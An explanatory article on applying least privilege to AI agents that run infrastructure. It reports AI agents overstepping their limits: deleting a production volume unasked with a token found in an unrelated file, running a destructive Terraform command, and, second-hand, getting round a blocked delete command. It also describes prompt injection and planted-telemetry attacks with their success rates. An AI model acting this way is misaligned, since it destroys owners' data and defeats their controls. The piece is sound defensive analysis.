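# Least privilege for AI agents that run infrastructure

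## Control planes, credentials and least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person and program should hold only the rights its task requires. Security engineers have applied it to human administrators and ordinary software since at least the 1970s. AI agents now restart services, change firewalls, deploy software and repair faults in live systems, sometimes without a person approving each step, so the rule has to cover them too. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a script, because an agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on what it has just read, instead of following steps its author wrote.

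These agents work in the control plane, the part of an infrastructure that decides and orders changes to it. The machines and services that do the work make up the data plane. Both terms come from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes* by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A router's data plane moves packets by a set of rules, and its control plane creates and distributes those rules. To launch a rented virtual machine, the control plane typically finds a physical host with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules. The machine then runs in the data plane. Whoever can launch a machine this way can usually also delete it, along with its disk.

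The orchestrator is the AI-driven component of the control plane that plans changes and has other components carry them out. It is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The orchestrator reads telemetry (the measurements and logs that running services emit), forms a diagnosis, plans a repair and then changes the live system by calling an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, a Microsoft training exercise for one such product, divides this process into seven steps: detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute, verify. In one Microsoft example, the agent finds that high memory use is slowing a web application, proposes a restart that may interrupt service for 30 to 60 seconds, and waits for an administrator to approve it. In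 autonomous mode, the agent restarts the application without waiting for approval and then reports what it did.

Products automate different amounts of this loop. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and advertises it as resolving incidents as well as investigating them. The software company New Relic's agent writes the repair code but leaves engineers to review and run it (DQChannels, *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes Agent targets complex cluster incidents*). *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at AWS that took an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and had a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, after which the engineer on call made the decision. Keeping a person at that point makes sense because an orchestrator can order the wrong change even when nobody has attacked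 it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI developer Anthropic, rates the company's own model as superhuman at observing logs but finds that it still struggles to tell causes from correlations.

### Identities, credentials and the path of one request

An identity is the name a control plane uses for a person or program. Older literature calls this a "principal", which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore "the unit of accountability". A permission is one allowed form of access to a resource, such as reading a log or writing a firewall rule. A role is a named bundle of permissions that an administrator attaches to an identity, usually for a specified part of the infrastructure. A super-user is an identity that can perform any operation on any resource,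 or can give itself permission to do so.

A credential is what an identity presents to prove it is what it claims to be, such as a password, private key or certificate. A token is a credential in the form of a string of characters. A login service typically issues it after the identity has proved itself, and a program then attaches it to each request. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so anyone who steals a copy has the same rights as the owner until the token expires.

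Microsoft's agent, for example, gets its own identity when it is created, and the cloud platform manages that identity's secrets. The owner then chooses between two permission levels, which Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* lists as Reader and Privileged. Reader gives the agent roles for viewing resources and querying logs, and Privileged adds roles for changing resources. Most of these roles apply only within the resource groups (named collections of resources) that the owner selects.

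To see what happens to a single request, suppose an orchestrator asks for a payments service to run in eight copies where it now runs in four. The company uses Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines. In version 1.35, Kubernetes handles the request in this order:

1. Authentication establishes who is asking. The server tries its configured methods (certificates, tokens and so on) one after another until one succeeds. If none does, it refuses with status code 401.
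2. Authorisation establishes whether that identity may do this. The server takes the username, the action and the object, and looks for a policy that allows the combination. In the documentation's example a user named Bob may read objects in the project "projectCaribou". His attempt to write there fails, and so does his attempt to read in "projectFish". The refusal carries status code 403.
3. Admission control examines the content of the change. A module at this stage could reject any request for more than, say, twenty copies, or alter the request before letting it through. It does not act on requests that merely read.
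4. The server validates the new object and writes it to its store. An audit log records the sequence of actions.

A request passes the second stage, authorisation, if any one module allows it, but fails the third, admission, if any one module rejects it. Adding a strict authorisation module beside a lax one therefore does not restrict what the lax one allows.

No stage checks why the orchestrator sent the request. A request with a valid token and a permitted action passes even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong or came from an outsider.

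### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder published their paper in 1975, when many widely used commercial systems had no protection between users. Penetration exercises had succeeded against every general-purpose system tested, and no known method of building a system ruled out flaws. They instead offered eight design principles, which they wrote "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. If a design violates a principle, they advised, the designer should review it and either account for the problem or show that it is unimportant. Limits on an orchestrator rest mainly on four of the eight principles.

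The first is least privilege itself. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and secondarily as a protection against misuse. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold any given right and so fewer need to be audited. For agents, it is hard to work out what the least privilege is. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent has no fixed code to check, and it receives its task as a sentence. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker needs permission to write in one comment box, but if it is next told to summarise the issue, it needs no write permission.

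Least privilege is easier to apply to infrastructure work, because an orchestrator has few jobs and its owner knows them in advance. Commercial permission controls are still coarse. An owner of Microsoft's agent can remove its access to an entire resource group but can't remove a single permission. The agent's role for managing alerts covers the whole subscription, which is the account that contains all the resource groups.

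Separation of privilege is the principle that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out, in 1973, how this applies to computers, and they give the bank safe-deposit box as an example. When different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. This protection is lost if an orchestrator can both request and approve a change, because it then holds both keys.

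Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when an orchestrator does much of its work. They also distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A token that still works an hour after its owner withdrew the underlying right is an example. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

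For an AI agent, the location of the check also matters. Instructing or training the model to refuse certain actions gives only a statistical guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and the attacker can keep trying. This is the argument for a broker, a component outside the AI that holds or issues the credentials and checks each request before it runs.

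The fourth principle, fail-safe defaults, goes back to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Access should depend on explicit permission, so that anything nobody thought about stays closed. A mistake in a list of permissions usually shuts out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may never show up in normal use. Microsoft's agent follows the principle when it assigns permissions, because the agent's identity has none if the owner assigns no resource groups. It departs from the principle in how much it supervises the agent's actions. The agent's general setting defaults to asking before it acts, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous operation, so an owner who overlooks the setting for those plans and tasks gets less supervision.

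### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it the right to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the billing information was lost. The user had no right to write to that file, and the compiler had been given its right for another purpose. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and the user's, but had no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that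 both identifies a file and authorises its use. Users could then direct output only to files they were entitled to write.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. In this indirect form, the attacker doesn't need access to the AI system, only a way to write something it will later read. Database software had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by separating commands from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from a single stream of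 input. David C concludes that the flaw may never be completely fixed, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

An orchestrator is an especially easy deputy to confuse. Hardy's attacker could only supply a file name, and needed to know the name of a valuable file. An orchestrator reads logs, error messages and support tickets, and strangers can write into many of these. Web servers, for instance, commonly log the address a visitor requests, including any words the visitor put in it. The orchestrator also has rights over the systems it reads about. Telling it to ignore every instruction it finds would not work, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents need some outside text to change what they do, such as a tool's documentation. Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare, because an attacker can still persuade a model that holds several legitimate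 capabilities to use the wrong one.

David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to constrain those tools with ordinary, non-AI safeguards. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an orchestrator from changing anything while it reads logs that strangers can write to, which is a strong reason to separate permissions for diagnosis from permissions for repair.

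An orchestrator is compromised when its requests no longer serve its owner, whether because of stolen credentials, planted instructions or the model's own behaviour. The authentication and authorisation steps above treat all three cases alike because the requests still carry the orchestrator's identity.

### An example company with 600 services

The later calculations all use an invented company that runs 600 services in six zones. A zone is a part of the infrastructure with its own credentials and boundary, so rights in one zone give none in another. The three production regions serve customers and have 150 services each. Staging, where engineers test new versions, has 130. Identity and networking has 12, including the login service that issues credentials for the whole company. Backups has 8.

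The orchestrator has four jobs. It scales services by adding or removing copies as demand changes, restarts failed services, deploys new versions to staging and then to one production region at a time, and restores lost data from backups. The table shows the access each job needs.

| Job | Production regions (3 × 150) | Staging (130) | Identity and networking (12) | Backups (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
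| Scale | read, change | read, change | read | none |
| Restart | read, change | read, change | read | none |
| Deploy | read, change | read, change | none | none |
| Restore | read, change | none | none | read |

When scaling, the orchestrator reads the networking zone to see whether free addresses remain for the new copies. Before a restart, it checks the same zone to rule out a network or login fault that a restart would not fix. Staging needs no restores because engineers can rebuild it from code. A separate scheduler writes the backups, and human administrators make all changes to identity and networking.

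Across all four jobs, the orchestrator needs to make changes in zones that hold 580 of the 600 services, and never in the zones that hold the other 20. It needs far less access at any one moment, since a restart changes one service in one region.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the AWS agent's tool calls are reads, and describes reads as safe and reversible. The figure comes from one team whose agent only triages alarms, so the share would probably be lower for an orchestrator that also deploys and restores. Reads are also safe only for the running system. The 8 backup services hold copies of production data, so permission to read them can expose customers' records from all three regions, and nobody can reverse a leak. Planted instructions also reach the model through reads.

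Changes to the 12 identity and networking services need the most care. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that finding out whether a user could reach a file also requires checking whether the user can change the file's access list, and then whether the user can change who may change that list. An orchestrator that can change the login service could issue itself credentials for the other five zones, which would make it a super-user in practice even if it were nominally limited to 12 of the 600 services.

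## How AI agents with broad infrastructure access have caused damage

An identity can bypass the login service and gain much wider rights than its owner intended by using a credential that someone left in a file. In April 2026, an AI agent found such a credential while working for PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was a coding assistant, but an orchestrator with similar rights could cause a similar loss because it uses the same kind of credential and sends the same kind of request to live infrastructure.

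### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave a detailed account of an incident on Friday 24 April, about 30 hours after it happened. An agent in the AI code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it met a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the disk on which a service keeps its data) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.

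To delete the volume, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent used it in a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

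When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That may be true, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation after the event is newly generated text, not a record of how it chose its action. The agent also quoted an instruction against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that instruction did not cover deleting a disk. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limit.

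Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that every token in effect gives super-user access and cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be further limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token had account scope, the widest of the three. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

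Railway is the better source on which scopes it offered, but Crane's complaint about operations is still valid because the three scopes restrict where a token works and not which operations it allows there. Managing the domains of live services requires access to production, so a token scoped to PocketOS's production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. The agent could not have deleted the volume with a token that allowed only domain changes.

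Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

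Crane published before the recovery was complete, so the three-month gap he describes was not the final loss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Botcrawl, a technology news site, reports that Crane also later posted that the data had been recovered. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own, but he does not say which copy Railway used.

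Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups. The delay protects a customer even when an agent holds an overly broad token, but only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. It doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites or leaks.

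In the example company, the damage from the same mistake would depend on the scope of the agent's credential. With a company-wide token, an agent working on staging could reach all 600 services, including the 8 that hold backups. A staging-only credential would limit it to 130 services, about 22% of the total, none of which serves customers.

### Grigorev's course platform

Two months earlier, a single command had wiped the platform where DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free data engineering courses, kept its students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes how he let the coding agent Claude Code operate Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform lists the real resources it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list, so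 what it deletes depends on which state file is in the working folder.

Grigorev wanted to host a second site, AI Shipping Labs, on AWS. Claude Code advised him to set it up separately. He chose to share the existing setup, which he thought would save $5 to $10 a month. His post and an interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, give this sequence for the night of 26 February 2026:

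1. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore started with an empty list and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six.
2. Claude Code began creating them without asking, because he had switched off its permission prompts. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and to leave production alone. Meanwhile he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop.
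4. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one. Terraform's list now contained the production platform, and Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy" because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

The command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and the cluster that ran its software. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. AWS also deleted the automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had not expected. The agent was working on a second site too, but he names only the course platform as lost. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get faster help,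 he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped state file and a credential that could delete the production database. Grigorev told Rootly that he does not blame Claude, since he saw the command and did not stop it. He faults the process that let the agent reach production.

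His approval failed as a safeguard because he gave it without seeing which resources the command would delete. If the prompt had listed the production database among them, he would have had a reason to refuse. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, gave the new site its own Terraform project, and began keeping backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup into a fresh database and runs a query to check that it works. He kept both sites in a single AWS account because he judged that separate accounts would be too much work for one person. He acknowledges that someone can still switch off deletion protection with a command, so it only slows down an agent whose credential allows it to do that.

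Blocking particular commands has a similar weakness. Grigorev recalls a social media post about a user who had blocked a common delete command, so Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a short program that deleted the files another way. The story is second-hand but plausible, because blocking the command did not remove the agent's permission to delete files.

### The Kiro interruption at AWS

Amazon's own engineers had a smaller accident in December 2025, and accounts of it conflict. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS and had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published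 its internal report on the cause.

The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also cites employees who said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The change would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not need it.

Amazon publicly blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times had reported two incidents involving AI tools. Amazon first told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, then later called the claim that a second incident affected AWS "entirely false".

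The two sides disagree about the scale of the damage and whether to blame the AI, but they agree that the engineer's access was too broad. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which closes the gap the employees described. Amazon also argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is true of the permissions, and it is a reason to narrow the role for everyone who uses it, but it doesn't justify giving an agent the whole role. An engineer may have permission to delete an environment for rare occasions and know when those are, while an agent working under the engineer's identity can use that permission whenever deletion looks like a solution.

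### Planted telemetry

The accidents at PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and AWS involved no attacker. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested what an outsider could do by attacking agents that diagnose and repair faults. AIOps is the industry's name for using AI in IT operations. The researchers ran a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service as test applications. They gave the agents access to each application's telemetry and let them run commands.

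The simulated attacker had no account inside the system and did not know how it worked. The attacker used the application's public interface to get text into the telemetry. The text described a false but believable cause for a fault and a routine-looking repair that would weaken the system's security. The researchers then recorded whether the agent adopted that repair.

The experiment covered all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each, for a total of 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, from 82% on the hotel service to 97% on the social network. Agents using GPT-4o adopted the harmful repair in 96% of their trials, compared with 84% for those using the more capable GPT-4.1. The model versions tested date from August 2024 and April 2025, so these rates may not hold for current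 models.

Ten well-known prompt injection phrasings all failed against the combination that had been easiest to attack. In 53.6% of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The tailored attack succeeded because it gave no orders and only supplied a wrong diagnosis, and a diagnosis is the kind of information an agent reads telemetry to find. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in logs would therefore not have protected it. The attack also consistently got past three existing prompt injection detectors.

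A trial counted as a success if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. A separate language model judged the match, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The later paper *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agents as "compromising their own clusters". This overstates what the study measured, because the 90% includes runs in which an agent only recommended the harmful repair.

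A person reviewing that recommendation might still have accepted it. In one run, the agent added the exact version of the application's web server to its diagnosis, a correct detail that the attacker had not supplied. Details like this make a false diagnosis more convincing, so requiring human approval does not reliably stop this kind of attack.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent can read it. During setup, the defender sends harmless marker text through the public interface and checks where it appears in the telemetry, to find the fields outsiders can fill. In operation, a program replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that many errors came from one user. Human operators keep the original records. When the researchers repeated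 their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before.

The rule that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote its input prevents an orchestrator from making repairs if it reads telemetry containing strangers' text. If the defence keeps all of that text from the orchestrator, it can both read telemetry and make repairs without breaking the rule. But the defence depends on finding every field that outsiders can fill, and it may fail on telemetry with no regular structure. It also does not cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool. The agent's rights stay as broad as before, so it can still make a harmful repair if it is misled in another way or makes a mistake.

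### The attack on Stryker

Misuse of a control plane can cause damage on a very large scale even when no AI is involved. On 11 March 2026 an intruder wiped much of the internal computer network of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with more than 53,000 employees. The intruder used Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' laptops and phones remotely. Intune can erase a device, for example after someone loses a laptop. In a letter of 16 March, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the wipe had made laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. The company also reported disruption to its order processing, manufacturing and shipping, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

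The most specific account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. According to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, the source said the intruder used a compromised administrator account to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's identity service, and then erased nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC.

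Handala, the hacking group that claimed responsibility for the attack, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. Stryker said its investigators had found no sign of stolen data, according to *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026). The lower device count is more credible because the group had an interest in exaggerating, though that count comes from a single source.

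Stryker at first said that the intruder had used no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026), dated 23 March, described this as the company's belief early in the investigation. Whether or not the intruder used malware, the wipe went through a legitimate management tool.

The intruder reportedly erased 80,000 devices in three hours, or about 440 a minute. No company loses laptops at that rate, so a cap on wipes would have caused Stryker little inconvenience in ordinary use. If Intune had required a second administrator's approval for more than 100 wipes an hour, the intruder could have erased only 300 devices in that time without approval, less than 0.4% of the reported number. The cap would have worked only if a Global Administrator could not lift it alone. The intruder's ability to create a new Global Administrator was therefore more dangerous than the right to wipe devices, since a Global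 Administrator can remove most of the limits placed on the account. An orchestrator with the same role could cause the same damage by misdiagnosing a problem.

### Why reported incidents cannot show how often agents cause damage

Four incidents and a laboratory study cannot show how often AI agents damage infrastructure. Calculating a rate requires the total number of changes that agents made, which incident reports do not include. Ten serious losses in a year, for example, would be one for every 10,000 changes if agents made 100,000 changes to live systems that year, but one for every 10 million if they made 100 million.

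The number of losses is also uncertain. Crane and Grigorev chose to publish what happened to them, but the Kiro interruption became public only because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Companies that restore their data quietly have little reason to tell anyone. Press interest skews the picture the other way, because a database deleted by an AI agent attracts more attention than one deleted by an engineer. Collections built from published accounts are skewed in both ways. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469 based on three reports.

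Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Testing that claim would require error counts for agents and for people doing comparable work, and Amazon's public reply includes neither. The 90% figure in the telemetry study can't replace those counts, because it measures how often attempted attacks succeeded, not how often attacks were attempted.

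### The right that was too broad in each case

An owner can still use these cases to choose limits, because each one shows which permission turned an error or an intrusion into a loss. The limits in the table are based on judgements about what would probably have happened if they had been in place. Each assumes that the agent or intruder could not have removed the limit, and the row on Kiro also assumes that the Financial Times described the agent's action correctly.

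| Case | Cause | Right that was too broad | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The agent tried to fix a staging fault by deleting a volume and used a token it found in an unrelated file | A token meant for domain changes could delete any volume in the account | A token that could change only domains |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The agent swapped the state file, and the owner approved "terraform destroy" without seeing what it would delete | An agent setting up a new site could delete the production database | Credentials for the new site that gave no rights over production |
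| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | The agent deleted and re-created an environment | The agent had all the permissions of an engineer whose own role was too broad | A narrower role for the agent, with a second person's approval for deletions in production |
| Telemetry study, 2026 | Outsiders planted a false diagnosis in the telemetry | An agent that read strangers' text could also change software and security settings | A broker that refused any repair outside a short approved list |
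| Stryker, March 2026 | An intruder took over an administrator's account | One account could create a super-user and erase every device | Agreement from a second administrator for new super-users and mass wipes |

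## Measuring what the orchestrator can reach and deciding what it may keep

PocketOS lost its database through a token that its owner had created for changing web domains. Because a credential's intended use is a poor guide to what it allows, an owner has to measure the orchestrator's effective authority before deciding what it may keep. Effective authority is everything an identity can cause to happen, directly or through other identities and tools it can use.

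*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) expresses effective authority as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource. Its example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in projects called repositories. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools on every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

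### Taking the inventory

An owner can measure and reduce an orchestrator's effective authority in four steps:

1. List every credential that the orchestrator and its tools hold. Include any that the orchestrator could find in files, settings or logs, since the PocketOS agent found its token in a file.
2. Expand each credential to its effective authority. Record which operations it allows on which resources, then add the permissions of every other identity the orchestrator could act through. Do the same for each added identity until no new ones appear.
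3. Compare the result with what the logs show the orchestrator used.
4. Remove every permission that none of its jobs needs.

A tool's reach is easy to underestimate, because it may offer the orchestrator only a restart command while holding an administrator's credential. Parkinson and colleagues treat such tools as potentially hostile, since a tool can use the full scope of any credential it holds. A cautious owner counts everything the credential allows as within the orchestrator's reach, unless there is good reason to trust the tool to refuse everything except restarts.

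Logs are also an imperfect guide to need. An orchestrator may go a year without restoring a backup and then need to restore one urgently. The owner should therefore check each unused permission against the list of jobs before removing it.

The table shows invented findings for the example company with 600 services. It divides operations into reading, changing, deleting data, and administering (changing who may do what).

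| Credential | Effective authority | Use in the past 90 days | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations role, for scaling and restarts | Read, change and delete data in 580 services | Changed 412 services, deleted no data | Read and change |
| Monitoring token, for diagnosis | Read 592 services | Read all 592 | Read |
| Pipeline account, for deployments | Everything in all 600 services, because it can edit a pipeline that runs as a super-user | Started 240 deployments, edited nothing | Start deployments, through a pipeline that can change only the 580 |
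| Backup account, for restores | Read and delete data in 8 services | None | Read |

With four kinds of operation and 600 services, a super-user holds 2,400 pairs of operation and service. Before the removals, the orchestrator held all of them through the pipeline, although its operations role covered only 580 services. It can now read 600 services and change 580, for a total of 1,180 pairs, or 49% of the original 2,400. It can no longer delete data or administer anything, and nothing it did in the 90 days depended on those permissions.

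The owner keeps the right to change the 168 production and staging services that the orchestrator did not change, because any of them could fail. The backup account keeps its read permission for the same reason, although the orchestrator doesn't need to hold it all the time.

Owners can also narrow a permission without removing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five ways to do this: limit which tools the agent can see, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, restrict what the agent may pass to it, limit how much data comes back, and limit how much authority a sub-agent receives. For a restart, an owner could hide the deletion tools, accept only the name of a service that has failed, and strip customers' details from the logs the tool returns.

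### Rights that amount to super-user access

Some permissions look narrow but let an identity obtain all the others. For example, an identity that can assign any role can give itself the most powerful one. Permission to add members to a group can have the same effect, since members inherit the group's permissions.

An identity also gains authority if it can run code as another identity. Virtual machines and automated jobs often have identities of their own, and code running on them acts with those identities' permissions. In Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine that could reach all of the account's storage buckets, where AWS customers keep files. An identity that can run a program on such a machine can in effect read the stored files.

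A deployment pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and installs software, needs credentials for every place it installs to, and whoever decides what the pipeline runs can use those credentials. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that only authorised people should control: the pipeline's definition, the events that start it, the code it runs, and the secrets it passes to each step. At least 30.9% of the repositories in the study had a pipeline that ran scripts from the same repository, so someone with permission to edit those scripts could change what the pipeline did even if its definition were locked.

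An identity can also escape its limits if it can change the policy that sets them. That policy includes permission rules, approval rules, lists of allowed actions and the settings of the software that enforces them.

None of the orchestrator's four jobs requires these rights, so they belong in its ceiling, the set of operations and combinations of rights that it may never receive. Automatic classification will find only some of them. AWS, for instance, sorts every action into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management, as Parkinson and colleagues note. Checking for Permissions management actions should catch role assignments, but it would miss edits to a script that a pipeline runs, because those are ordinary writes.

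### Scoring permissions in Azure

A list of several thousand permissions is hard to compare with last month's list. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) reduces an identity's control-plane permissions in Microsoft's Azure cloud to one number between 0 and 999. In Azure, a tenant covers the whole organisation and contains management groups, which contain subscriptions, then resource groups, resources and sub-resources. Parisel weights each permission by its type and by how much of this hierarchy it covers. An action is an operation such as restarting a machine, and a wildcard permits every operation.

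| Scope | Wildcard | Write | Action | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 900 | 600 | 90 | 9 |
| Management group | 800 | 500 | 80 | 8 |
| Subscription | 700 | 400 | 70 | 7 |
| Resource group | – | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Resource | – | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Sub-resource | – | 100 | 20 | 2 |

The score adds the identity's highest weight for writing, its highest for actions and its highest for reading. A wildcard counts as writing. A super-user over the whole tenant scores 900 + 90 + 9 = 999. An identity that can write, act and read throughout a subscription, without a wildcard, scores 400 + 70 + 7 = 477.

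Each type of permission has its own decimal digit, so an owner can read the components back from the total. Parisel's proof of this assumes that every weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones. His write weights don't meet that condition (300 is not more than 100 + 200), but the result is still true because the digits are separate. He also lists 690 as the score for read-only access to a tenant, although his weights give 9. Owners should calculate scores from the weights instead.

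A second number, the data score, measures how widely an identity can read or write stored data. For any two places where the identity has such access, let *d* be the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the tenant at depth 0 and the top management groups at depth 1. The distance between the two places is 1/2^(2d+1), doubled if the identity can both read and write at the higher of the two levels. The data score is the largest distance between any two of these places, and its maximum is 1.

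Suppose the example company makes each of its six zones a subscription at depth 2. One management group contains the three production regions, another contains staging, and a third contains identity and networking together with backups. The scores are then as follows.

| What the orchestrator can do | Services it can change | Control score | Data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, by editing the pipeline | 600 | 999 | 1 |
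| All four jobs, after the removals | 580 | 477 | 1 |
| Scale, restart and deploy | 580 | 477 | 0 |
| Scale, restart and deploy in staging only | 130 | 477 | 0 |
| Restart one service | 1 | 44 | 0 |

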